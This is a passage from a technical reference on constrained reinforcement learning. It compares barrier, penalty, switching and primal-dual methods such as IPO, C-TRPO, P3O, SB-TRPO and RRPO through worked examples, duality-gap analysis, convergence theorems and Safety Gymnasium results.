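They also loosened the limit in the Gather task to an average of one bomb per run. IPO and CPO then earned almost as much reward as agents without a limit, but CPO's agent hit about one bomb per run and IPO's only about 0.25. This may be because CPO's implied multiplier λ is zero below the limit, which gives its agent no incentive to avoid the bombs it is allowed to hit. IPO's agent avoids bombs whenever it can do so with little loss of reward, since its λ is always positive.

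IPO lost its lead in later tests. Belouadah and colleagues ran it on nine newer tasks with a cost limit of 25, and its final cost exceeded the limit in eight of them, by 0.6 to 9.7. An exact barrier would prevent this, but a practical version can end up outside the limit because it estimates its slack from a limited number of runs and takes steps of finite length.

### Keeping every policy safe during training

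Near the limit, the gradient of the barrier objective changes so fast that a fixed step size is dangerous. With a step size of 0.01 in the one-choice example, a single update would take the agent from x = 0.45 to x = 0.54. In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Usmanova, As and colleagues therefore make the step size depend on the slack. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) apply this method, LB-SGD, to CMDPs and prove guarantees for it.

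Let a be a cautious estimate of the slack, one that is probably too low, and let v be a cautious estimate of how fast the cost changes in the direction of the step, one that is probably too high. As in the safe gradient flow, K limits how fast the cost gradient can change. LB-SGD allows a step of length at most

a / (√(Ka) + 2v).

A step of length ℓ raises the cost by at most vℓ + ½Kℓ². Substituting the longest allowed step bounds this increase by a/2, so no update uses more than half of the remaining slack. A second rule shortens the step further where the gradient of the barrier objective changes quickly, to keep the agent from oscillating. With exact estimates and t = 20, the agent in the one-choice example moves from 0.45 to 0.475, 0.4875 and 0.490, then slowly approaches 0.495 without passing it.

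When the method uses estimates, the guarantee holds only with high probability, as it does for the safe gradient flow. With one limit, if the chance of a bad estimate is at most p per update, the chance that any policy in T updates exceeds the limit is at most pT. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the designer knows a strictly feasible policy to start from and that, near the limit, some change to the parameters always lowers the cost at a fixed rate or faster.

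They also repair the weak step in IPO's proof. For any policy within the limits, they show that

lost reward ≤ m/t + (1 + sum of the λs)√ε_b/(1 − γ) + C × (length of the barrier objective's gradient).

The λs are the implied multipliers, and ε_b measures how badly the chosen type of policy can represent advantages. At a stationary point the last term is zero. If the policy is also flexible enough for ε_b to be zero, only Liu and colleagues' m/t remains. The proof doesn't need the problem to be convex in the parameters, but it does need C to be finite. C is finite only if every parameter change that affects behaviour does so by more than some minimum amount. The usual policies for discrete actions break this condition as they become nearly deterministic.

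The guarantee takes an enormous amount of data. Since λ is inversely proportional to the slack, a small error in the slack causes a large error in λ. For a fixed accuracy, the number of runs per update grows with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack multiplies the number of runs by 16. In the one-choice example, a run has a cost of 0 or 2, so the average over 100 runs has a typical error of 0.1. The slack at x = 0.495 is 0.01, and estimating it to within 10% would take about a million runs.

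The total data needed for a final policy within ε of the best grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. With one constraint, the formula also contains the 22nd power of the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Another factor may cancel part of this, but at least the tenth power remains, which is 10²⁰ for γ = 0.99.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a small grid world. It stayed within the limits without step-size tuning, whereas IPO and a Lagrangian method were safe only after manual tuning.

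### A barrier inside the trust region

IPO and LB-SGD change the objective, so for any fixed t they stop short of the best policy. Milosevic and colleagues avoid this loss in C-TRPO, a version of TRPO that leaves the objective alone and builds the barrier into the distance between policies. The trust region then consists of the policies for which

KL divergence + β × barrier divergence ≤ δ.

With a logarithmic barrier, the barrier divergence of an update that changes the slack from s to s′ is s′/s − log(s′/s) − 1. This is zero if the slack stays the same, about 0.001 if the update uses 5% of it, 0.19 if it uses half, and infinite if it uses all. Every policy in the trust region therefore has an estimated cost below the limit. For their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues preferred a barrier based on s log s, which stays finite at the limit but is still undefined beyond it.

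C-TRPO has an implied multiplier too. In the quadratic approximation that it uses to compute its step, the barrier replaces the matrix H with H + kbbᵀ, where k is β/s² for the logarithm and β/s for the other barrier. A standard formula for inverting such a matrix shows that the step is a multiple of

H⁻¹(g − λb), with λ = kr/(1 + kS),

where r and S are the same quantities as in CPO's update. As the slack goes to zero, k grows without bound and λ approaches r/S, which is CPO's multiplier for a policy exactly on the limit.

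C-TRPO's multiplier comes close to this value much earlier than CPO's. In the two-parameter example, where y adds 3 to the reward per unit and has no cost, CPO has λ = 3.3 at a cost of 0.97 and reaches the limit in a single update. With β = 1 and the s log s barrier, C-TRPO has λ = 4.96 and moves almost parallel to the limit, raising x by only 0.0005 and y by 0.019. As β goes to zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

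Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealized version of C-TRPO, with continuous updates and exact gradients, never leaves the safe region and converges to the best constrained policy. The proof requires a parameterization that can represent every policy. The practical algorithm takes finite steps based on estimates, so it can still break the limit. It then takes recovery steps like CPO's, but continues until the cost is at most 80% of the limit. Without this margin, an agent that starts outside the safe region can get stuck just inside the limit, where there is hardly any slack.

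C-TRPO was tested on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots, with five training runs per task. Four tasks penalize speed and four penalize contact with unsafe objects or areas. Safety during training was measured by the total amount by which the policies exceeded the limit. In the speed tasks, C-TRPO's total was 244 for the four-legged robot, compared with 1,324 for CPO, 105 compared with 1,142 for a two-legged runner, and 1,056 compared with 3,568 for a hopping robot. C-TRPO's total was higher than CPO's only for the humanoid, at 186 compared with 117.

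C-TRPO helped much less in the navigation tasks. It reduced total violation by about a third compared with CPO in a race-car task, but in the other three the two methods were within 4% of each other, and C-TRPO's final cost was above the limit. Its rewards were close to CPO's in most tasks. The recovery margin accounts for only part of the improvement, since C-TRPO without it still had a lower total violation than CPO with it.

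### Following the central path

As t grows, the solutions of the barrier problem form a curve called the central path, which stays inside the limit and reaches it only at the end. In the one-choice example, the path consists of the points x = 0.5 − 1/(10t). Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that following this path helps a neural network find good policies. An agent that reaches the limit early may settle at a poor policy there because it has less room to improve in other ways.

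With very small steps, C-TRPO follows the central path, but its updates require a lot of computation and it needs a separate recovery phase. C3PO approximates C-TRPO's path with PPO's updates, which require less computation. Its main rule is that one update may raise the estimated cost by at most a fraction w of the slack. The safe gradient flow has a similar rule. With w = 0.05, the value Milosevic and colleagues used, an agent in the one-choice example that starts at zero cost needs at least 45 updates to reduce its slack to 0.1 and another 45 to reach 0.01.

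For updates that raise the cost, this rule is equivalent to capping the logarithmic barrier divergence at about 0.0013 when w = 0.05. Unlike the divergence, the rule also works when the cost already exceeds the limit, in which case C3PO requires the update to remove the entire excess. To enforce the rule, C3PO penalizes the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the allowed cost. If w = 1, the allowed cost is the limit, and C3PO becomes the older method P3O.

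### Penalties on the excess alone

P3O, or Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, is the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed as an alternative to IPO. In its simplest form, the agent maximizes

J(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

The coefficient κ resembles the fixed weight from the first section but applies only to cost above the limit. In the one-choice example, a fixed weight of 6 on all cost leads to x = 0. With κ = 6 on the excess, the objective is 10x up to x = 0.5 and 6 − 2x beyond it, so the maximum is at x = 0.5. Any κ above 5 gives the same answer. If κ is below 5, the agent always takes the risky action.

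Optimization theorists call such a penalty exact because it recovers the constrained solution at a finite κ, whereas a logarithmic barrier does so only as t goes to infinity. Zhang and colleagues state that the penalty is exact if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier, but equality is not enough. With κ = 5 in the example, every x from 0.5 to 1 gives an objective of 5, so policies that break the limit tie with the correct one. The C3PO paper's version for convex problems correctly requires κ to be strictly larger. The P3O proof, like IPO's, also assumes that a KKT point maximizes the Lagrangian, which may be false for a neural network.

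Like CPO, P3O evaluates a new policy on the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this approximation grows in proportion to κ, so a very large κ is not necessarily safe. One of their solutions starts with a small κ and raises it by a constant factor at every step, up to a maximum, until the policy leaves the trust region.

The other option is to keep κ fixed but rescale the reward and cost advantages to a standard size. At x = 0.5 in the example, the reward advantages are 5 and −5 and the cost advantages are 1 and −1. After rescaling, both pairs are 1 and −1, so the multiplier is 1 in the new units. It would still be 1 if the risky action earned 1,000 instead of 10, which helps explain why one value of κ can work for many tasks.

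In the Circle task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, P3O had a reward of 254 and a cost of 46. CPO had a reward of 214 and a cost of 58, and a learned multiplier had a reward of 190 and a cost of 28. In the Gather task with a cost limit of 0.5, P3O had a reward of 4.6 and a cost of 0.51, CPO had 3.1 and 0.73, and the learned multiplier had 3.5 and 0.48. All figures are averages over five training runs.

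P3O did less well on the Safety Gymnasium tasks. The C3PO paper reports these averages for the final policies, with a limit of 25:

| Task | P3O reward | P3O cost | C3PO reward | C3PO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed | 3,122 | 21.2 | 3,043 | 15.0 |
| Two-legged runner, speed | 3,020 | 27.0 | 2,458 | 13.3 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5,492 | 4.2 | 5,389 | 1.2 |
| Hopping robot, speed | 1,633 | 14.6 | 1,674 | 9.9 |
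| Car pressing buttons | 0.2 | 40.9 | 2.3 | 53.4 |
| Point mass reaching goals | 5.7 | 17.1 | 23.8 | 37.9 |
| Race car on a circle | 0.9 | 13.1 | 25.9 | 5.0 |
| Point mass pushing a box | 0.7 | 14.1 | 4.5 | 20.2 |

Each method met the limit in six of the eight tasks. Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C3PO earns more reward than earlier penalty methods and keeps to the limit more strictly. The race car results support this, since C3PO earned far more reward there at less than half the cost. But in the point-mass goal task, it earned its extra reward by going well over the limit, and in the speed tasks it mostly traded reward for safety. C3PO also used its own value of κ, so w may not explain all of the differences.

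With an exact penalty, the agent ends up trading reward against cost at the shadow price on average, even if the penalty's coefficient κ is much higher. Suppose that κ = 20 and that each update in the one-choice example changes x by 0.001 times the gradient. The gradient is 10 below the limit and 10 − 40 = −30 above it. The agent takes three steps up for every step down, so the weight of 20 applies to one update in four, and the average weight is 5, the shadow price. With κ = 200, the average weight is again 5 because the agent overshoots the limit only once in 40 updates, but the update after each overshoot moves x from 0.51 to 0.12. A designer who uses an exact penalty therefore needs only an upper bound on the shadow price, preferably one that is not far too high.

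## Zero limits and problems with a duality gap

The primal methods described so far all have an implied multiplier, which usually equals the shadow price in the one-choice example. In other problems, a primal method might reach a policy that no multiplier would select. A limit of zero is an obvious case to check, because a designer would use one to prohibit something.

### A limit of zero

If costs are never negative, the average cost can be zero only if practically every run has zero cost. A limit of zero on the average therefore rules out the occasional high-cost run that a positive limit allows. For this reason, *AutoCost* (2023) treats a zero limit on expected cost as equivalent to safety in every state the agent visits.

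In the one-choice example with d = 0, the best policy is x = 0. This policy maximizes the Lagrangian, (10 − 2λ)x, for every λ ≥ 5, so the optimal multiplier is not unique. The lowest optimal multiplier is 5, the rate at which the reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. There is no upper bound because no policy could meet a tighter limit.

When the limit is 1, no fixed weight selects x = 0.5, as shown earlier, but when the limit is 0, every weight above 5 selects x = 0. More generally, in any CMDP with finitely many states and actions where some policy has zero cost, a high enough fixed weight leads to the same behaviour as a prohibition. Each deterministic policy with a positive cost has a ratio, which is the reward it earns beyond the best zero-cost policy divided by its cost. There are finitely many of these ratios, and any weight above the largest makes every policy with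 a positive cost worse than the best zero-cost policy. In the example, the largest ratio is 10/2 = 5.

With continuous actions, there may be no finite multiplier large enough to enforce a zero limit. Suppose an agent chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, with a reward of v and a cost of v². A zero limit on cost requires v = 0. If the cost is instead weighted by a multiplier λ of at least 0.5, the agent chooses v = 1/(2λ), which is above zero however large λ is. No finite multiplier can therefore match a strict prohibition, but the practical difference may be tiny. At λ = 1,000, the cost is one four-millionth.

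A zero limit is a problem for most of the methods in this reference, because no policy is strictly feasible. The logarithmic barrier is undefined for every policy. CRPO tolerates costs up to η above the limit, so with η = 0.1 its cost would hover around 0.1. The problem also affects the theory of Lagrangian methods. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) bounds the optimal multipliers by 2/φ, where φ is the slack of a strictly feasible policy, and this bound goes to infinity as φ goes to zero.

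When the limit is zero, a learned multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. With the settings of the earlier example (x = 0.5, λ = 0 and α = 1 at the start), x reaches zero after 31 updates, and λ stays at about 22 from then on. This is harmless in the example, where any λ above 5 is correct. But a neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so some cost remains and λ keeps growing. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which learns a separate multiplier for each state, proves that the multiplier goes to infinity in any state where no policy can meet the limit. Wagner and colleagues add that performance becomes very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, because training cannot lower one that is too high.

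### SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues designed Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) for zero limits. They motivate it with a small problem in which CPO gets stuck. In effect, an agent can enter a room to earn a reward, and once inside can take a safe or a dangerous action. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action.

Let p be the probability that the agent enters the room and q the probability that it takes the dangerous action once inside. The trust region limits the KL divergence, so no update can lower q all the way to zero. The policy therefore never meets the zero limit, and CPO takes only recovery steps. These steps never raise p, because entering the room adds to the expected cost as long as q is positive. The agent may learn to behave safely inside the room, but it will never enter more often than it did at the start.

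A fixed weight λ on cost would avoid this problem. Ignoring discounting, the agent would maximize p(1 − λq), so it would benefit from entering once q fell below 1/λ. CPO fails here because its recovery step acts as if λ were infinite.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the possible reduction in cost. If c_k is the lowest expected cost in the trust region around the current policy π_k, the ideal update is

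maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β(J_C(π_k) − c_k),

with π also in the trust region. The safety bias β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the update reduces the cost as much as it can, as CPO's recovery step does. A lower β leaves part of the step free for raising reward.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the expected cost converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest value achievable at that cost. They assume that the algorithm solves every update exactly.

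The practical version computes two full trust-region steps, Δ_r to raise reward and Δ_c to lower cost, and takes the weighted average

Δ = (1 − w)Δ_r + wΔ_c.

SB-TRPO uses the smallest w for which the estimated cost falls by β times the reduction that Δ_c alone would achieve. The weighted average of the two steps is in the trust region because both steps are. It is also a multiple of H⁻¹(g − λb), so SB-TRPO too has an implied multiplier, λ = (w/(1 − w))√(q/S), where q and S are defined as in CPO's update.

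In the earlier two-parameter example, y adds 3 to the reward per unit and nothing to the cost. With δ = 0.0002, β = 0.75 and a cost well above zero, the possible updates are:

| Update | Change in x | Change in y | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | −0.015 | +0.013 | 6.7 |
| SB-TRPO's weighted average | −0.015 | +0.001 | 36 |
| CPO's recovery step | −0.020 | 0 | infinite |

The weighted average reduces cost by the required amount but makes much less progress on y than the exact solution. Its guarantee is also weaker. A small enough step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient is nonzero, but Wagner and colleagues can rule out a loss of reward only when the direction that lowers cost doesn't also lower reward.

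### Results with a zero limit

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, including the hardest level of the navigation tasks, and set every baseline's cost limit to zero. The table below shows the percentage of episodes without any cost, then the average reward, over five training runs. The methods in the last two columns use a learned multiplier.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
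|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 1.0 | 89%, 12 | 97%, 0.6 | 81%, 13 | 86%, 8.7 |
| Point mass pushing a box | 79%, 0.4 | 77%, −1.6 | 79%, −1.4 | 83%, −1.7 | 78%, −0.7 | 59%, −0.5 |
| Car pushing a box | 71%, 0.5 | 93%, −1.4 | 82%, −0.6 | 88%, −1.3 | 89%, −0.2 | 65%, −0.2 |
| Point mass reaching goals | 68%, 2.4 | 86%, −1.5 | 81%, −1.6 | 88%, −2.5 | 79%, 0.1 | 47%, 2.8 |
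| Car reaching goals | 66%, 2.1 | 82%, −0.9 | 77%, −1.0 | 89%, −2.1 | 75%, 0.3 | 45%, 2.6 |
| Hopping robot, speed | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 72%, 750 | 100%, 4 | 60%, 160 | 58%, 890 |
| Swimming robot, speed | 98%, 49 | 99%, −4 | 13%, −8 | 97%, −18 | 33%, 21 | 57%, 40 |

No method enforced the prohibition in the four tasks with goals or boxes. SB-TRPO broke it in about a third of episodes when the agent had to reach goals. CPO and C-TRPO were safer there, but mostly because their agents gave up on the task. In videos of the car, agents trained with either method avoid the area with the goals and hazards, and a negative reward means the agent tended to move away from its goal. SB-TRPO was the only one of the six methods to earn a positive reward in all seven tasks.

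The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO because Wagner and colleagues chose β after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, while the baselines kept the default settings of an existing software library. SB-TRPO's results also depend on how it estimates advantages. With a learned estimator and the same β, its reward was higher, but only 40% of the car's goal-reaching episodes were safe.

Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit to 15 for some baselines. They conclude that this made the agents much less safe on the easier tasks without improving reward much. The results for the swimming robot support this conclusion, since CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%, but the results for the car on a circle do not. Even with unsafe episodes counted as zero reward, CPO's average reward on the car task rose from 1.0 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.5 to 11, while their shares of safe episodes fell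 to 54% and 69%.

### Why ordinary CMDPs have no duality gap

A zero limit in a finite problem allows many multipliers. For a primal method to do something that no multiplier could, the problem must have a duality gap. Ordinary CMDPs do not have one, even though reward and cost are neither convex nor concave in the policy. In the room example, for instance, the cost is the product pq.

The explanation is a change of variables. Instead of action probabilities, consider how often the agent takes each action in each state, with discounting:

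f(s, a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t).

The expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of f(s, a) times the reward, divided by 1 − γ. The expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in f. The only restrictions on f are that it is never negative and that the flow into each state equals the flow out. These are also linear, so the problem is a linear program. Dividing f(s, a) by the sum of f over all actions in state s converts the solution into a policy.

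So a single policy can achieve any mixture of what two policies achieve. Suppose one agent always enters the room and takes the dangerous action, while another never enters. A policy that enters half the time and then always takes the dangerous action has half of the first agent's reward and cost. If the best reward is 2 under one limit and 4 under another, a limit halfway between them allows at least 3. The curve of best reward against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. At any point on such a curve, except possibly at its ends, some straight line touches the curve and never goes below it. The slope of that line is an optimal multiplier.

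*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for continuous states and actions too, assuming bounded rewards and a strictly feasible policy. The proof also assumes that the agent can use any stochastic policy. If the one-choice agent could choose only x = 0 or x = 1, its best reward under a limit of 1 would be 0. The best bound from any multiplier would still be 5, leaving a duality gap of 5.

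Neural networks fall between these cases. Suppose a network can match any policy in every state to within ε, adding up the differences in probability over all actions. Paternain and colleagues show that the best value any multiplier can certify for the network is then at most

(R + λ′C)ε/(1 − γ)

below the best constrained reward over all policies. Here R and C are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ′ is the optimal multiplier after tightening the limit by Cε/(1 − γ). With a zero limit, no policy can meet the tighter limit, so λ′ is infinite and the bound says nothing.

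Paternain and colleagues also warn that common networks may not be flexible enough for a small ε. Many output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network could not represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. In a grid-world experiment where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, they forced groups of neighbouring cells to share one policy. The duality gap grew as the groups got larger.

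### Requirements under worst-case dynamics

The linear program also requires knowing how the world responds to actions. A robust CMDP instead has a set of possible dynamics, and the designer judges the reward and each constraint by their worst case over that set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a problem can have a duality gap.

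In the example, an agent is either at home or away. It earns 1 for every step at home and must spend at least a certain discounted amount of time away. When away, it always returns on the next step. At home, it tries to leave with probability x, and each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5, so the total discounted time is 2.

The worst case for the reward is that 75% of attempts succeed, because time away earns nothing. The worst case for the requirement is that only 25% succeed. With these values, their formulas become

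worst-case reward = 16/(8 + 3x) and worst-case time away = 2x/(8 + x).

The agent can guarantee a time of at most 2/9, even if it always tries to leave. Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a required time of 1, which is therefore impossible to meet, so their published gap of 21/22 is wrong. A requirement of 1/9 shows the gap correctly. The agent then needs x = 8/17 (about 0.47), which earns 1.70.

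Because this constraint is a minimum, the Lagrangian adds λ times the time away beyond 1/9. Its values for three policies are:

| λ | x = 0 | x = 8/17 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 1.733 | 1.700 | 1.721 |
| 2.43 | 1.730 | 1.700 | 1.725 |
| 27/11 ≈ 2.45 | 1.727 | 1.700 | 1.727 |
| 2.50 | 1.722 | 1.700 | 1.732 |

At every λ, one of the extremes scores higher than the correct policy, whereas in the original one-choice problem the correct policy tied with the others at λ = 5. The lowest bound any multiplier gives is 1.727, so the duality gap is about 0.027.

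The duality gap comes from the shape of the trade-off curve. If the agent must be able to guarantee a time away of v, its best worst-case reward is (2 − v)/(1 + v), a curve that lies below the straight line between its end points. If the chance of success were known, the reward would be 2 − v, which is a straight line, and there would be no gap.

The curve still has a slope at v = 1/9, where the agent gives up 2.43 units of reward per unit of extra time away, so the problem has a well-defined shadow price. With λ = 2.43, the correct policy satisfies the KKT conditions, but it is the worst choice for the Lagrangian rather than the best. No value of λ makes it the best choice.

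A Lagrangian method that fully re-optimizes the policy for each λ would jump between never trying to leave and always trying. A method that takes small gradient steps would move away from the correct policy and multiplier after any disturbance, even if it started there, because the curvature that damps oscillations in other problems has the opposite sign here. Ma and colleagues note that a duality gap does not by itself prove that every Lagrangian method fails.

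The agent can also close the gap by tossing a coin before each run to decide whether it will never try to leave or always try. Its worst-case time away is then half of 2/9, which meets the requirement, and its worst-case reward is 1.727, which is higher than the best single policy's. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) base their method on strong duality in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*. Ma and colleagues explain that this strong duality comes from choosing a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round.

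In an ordinary CMDP, the coin would add nothing, because a single policy could match its visit frequencies. Here, the matching policy depends on the unknown dynamics. It would have to try to leave 47% of the time if a quarter of attempts succeed, and 42% if three quarters do. The duality gap therefore exists only when the designer requires a single policy that randomizes at each step.

### RRPO

Ma and colleagues propose Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which takes constraint steps under the same rule as CRPO but uses worst-case values. RRPO also stores the reward of the best acceptable policy so far and takes a reward step if the current reward is below the stored one by more than the tolerance. If neither step is needed, it updates the stored reward and saves the policy. The published pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in this case, so an implementation would have to add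 a reward step to keep improving.

Switching works in the example above because it doesn't need to maximize a Lagrangian. The agent raises x when its time away is too short and lowers x otherwise, so x settles around 8/17. With a constant step size, the agent takes about 2.43 constraint steps for every reward step. A switching method can reach a policy that no multiplier selects, but the ratio of constraint steps to reward steps still gives the local rate.

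RRPO returns the saved policy, whereas CRPO draws one at random. Ma and colleagues found that returning the saved policy made the final policy's reward vary much less. They prove that after T updates, both the lost reward and the constraint violation are at most the sum of a term proportional to 1/√T and one proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. That size is the largest total variation distance between two possible dynamics, which is 0.5 in the example. The proof assumes accurate estimates of worst-case values and a minimum probability of visiting every state.

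More training does not reduce the second term. Ma and colleagues left it out of an earlier version and added it after online discussion exposed a mistake in the proof. They acknowledge that CRPO, trained on a single model of the world without allowance for uncertainty, should have a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RRPO handles uncertainty better than CRPO.

The experiments give some evidence that it does. In a 4-by-6 grid world, a short path to the target passes close to obstacles and a longer one avoids them. The agent trained in a world where every move worked as intended, but the test world was slippery. RRPO learned the longer path and CRPO the shorter one. In a task where a car has to climb a hill without going too fast, RRPO also had a much lower cost than CRPO when gravity was stronger than in training.

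CRPO has no learned multiplier either, so these two comparisons test the value of planning for the worst case, not of avoiding a multiplier. A more relevant test used a simulated running robot with an energy limit, where RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust method with a learned multiplier.

### The epigraph form

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different weakness of Lagrangian methods. Even at the right λ, the gradients of reward and cost can cancel at a poor policy, because each is computed under different worst-case dynamics. The paper constructs a problem with only two possible dynamics in which a gradient method gets stuck at such a policy.

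Their alternative sets a target y for the reward and looks for the policy that minimizes

max(y − J(π), J_C(π) − d),

where J and J_C are worst-case values. If the minimum is zero or less, some policy within the limit reaches the target, and the algorithm raises y. Otherwise it lowers y. Each time, it halves the range in which the best reward can lie. To find the policy, it follows the gradient of whichever term is larger, so it never adds the two gradients. This resembles switching, with the target as one more constraint. In the home-and-away example, a target of 1.70 leads to x = 8/17.

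*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) argues that the repeated search over y needs a lot of data and can fail when value estimates are noisy. A more serious flaw was later found in the original paper's proof that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy. The proof relied on the inner minimization having no poor local solutions, but Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that it can have them. Their example has three states, two actions and two possible dynamics. In it, a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is better than all its neighbours, although another policy has a cost of 0.1. A gradient method that starts at the poor policy stays near it. An erratum to the 2024 paper withdraws its main guarantee.

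The 2026 paper also proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP can be NP-hard, even when the uncertainty for each state-action pair is independent of the others. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve all such problems, with or without a multiplier.

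## Guarantees compared with those of Lagrangian methods

A theorem about constraint violation may cover every policy during training, the average over training, a policy drawn at random from the training run, or only the last policy. Theorems for primal and Lagrangian methods often differ in which of these they cover, so the methods' rates can be less comparable than they look.

### What an average can hide

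Suppose that training on the one-choice example alternates between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9. The costs are 0.2 and 1.8, so the average cost equals the limit of 1, and the average reward is 5, the best attainable under that limit. Yet half of the policies exceed the limit by 0.8. A policy drawn at random from the training run also has an expected cost of 1, but the deployed agent has a cost of either 0.2 or 1.8 for as long as it operates.

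*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, where policies below the limit offset policies above it, from hard violation, which sums only the excesses. In the example, the soft violation returns to zero every two updates, while the hard violation grows by 0.8 over the same two updates. Even a bound on hard violation limits only the total, so it does not guarantee that each episode is safe.

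An average guarantee does show that a good policy exists, since in an ordinary CMDP a single policy can match the average of many. In the one-choice example, that policy is x = 0.5. In larger problems, we have to average the policies' visit frequencies to find it, because averaging their action probabilities can produce a policy with a higher cost than any of the originals. In the earlier room example, only a dangerous action inside the room has a cost. One policy always enters and acts safely, while another never enters but would act dangerously inside. Both have zero cost. If we average their action probabilities, the agent enters half the time and acts dangerously on half of those visits, for a cost of 0.25.

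A neural network does not store its visit frequencies, so practitioners usually deploy the last policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore calls convergence of the last policy the natural goal for theory.

CRPO's random draw is safer because it covers only accepted policies, whose estimated cost is within the tolerance. A designer can also skip the draw and keep the accepted policy with the highest estimated reward. The best of a set is at least as good as its average, so CRPO's theorem also holds for this policy, apart from estimation error. The alternating example has no good policy to keep, because x = 0.9 breaks the limit and x = 0.1 earns a reward of only 1.

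### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO's theorem with one for NPG-PD, a Lagrangian method that Ding, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. NPG-PD takes natural gradient steps, as CRPO's theorem also assumes, but each step follows reward minus λ times cost, and λ then rises or falls with the measured violation.

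The analysis assumes a strictly feasible policy π̄ with slack φ, meaning that its cost is at most d − φ. This slack limits the optimal multiplier λ\*. No policy can have a Lagrangian above the best constrained reward J\* at λ\*, so J(π̄) + λ\*φ ≤ J\* and

λ\* ≤ (J\* − J(π̄))/φ.

In the one-choice example, the policy x = 0 earns no reward and has a slack of 1, so λ\* ≤ 5. If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1, the bound is at most 1/((1 − γ)φ). NPG-PD keeps λ below twice that value.

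For finitely many states and actions and exact evaluation of each policy, the extended paper by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, gives these bounds after T updates:

- average lost reward ≤ 7/((1 − γ)²√T)
- average violation ≤ (2/φ + 4φ)/((1 − γ)²√T)

The proof first shows that, for any fixed λ in the allowed range, the average lost reward plus λ times the average violation is at most some small error. It then sets λ to its maximum, C. A single policy has the same reward and violation as these averages, and no policy's reward can exceed J\* by more than λ\* times its violation. The violation is therefore at most the error divided by C − λ\*, which is why C has to be well above λ\*.

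In the tabular case, the 2020 paper already proved a 1/√T rate for both reward and violation. For more general policies, the reward rate was the same, but the violation bound shrank only as T^(−1/4), which is the rate Xu and colleagues said CRPO improves on. At that rate, halving the violation bound takes sixteen times as many updates, rather than four times as many.

The slower rate came from how the 2020 paper handled λ. Each update adds α times the violation to λ, so if λ starts at zero and never reaches a ceiling, the average violation is at most λ_T/(αT), where λ_T is the final multiplier. With α = 1/√T, this bound is λ_T/√T. For general policies, the 2020 paper had no ceiling on λ, and its style of argument shows only that λ grows no faster than T^(1/4), which gives a violation of order T^(−1/4).

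The extended paper restored the ceiling and used a different proof. It obtained a 1/√T rate for both reward and violation, apart from an error that depends on how well the policy class fits the problem. The result covers log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features, and general smooth policies. CRPO therefore no longer has a better rate than the Lagrangian method, which still uses a learned multiplier.

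All these bounds still concern averages, as do those in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses the same upper limit on λ.

### Making the last policy converge

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that averages conceal oscillation and overshooting. Their main remedy is regularization. They reward the policy for randomness, measured by its entropy, and make λ leak:

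λ ← λ + α(J_C(π) − d − τλ), within the allowed range.

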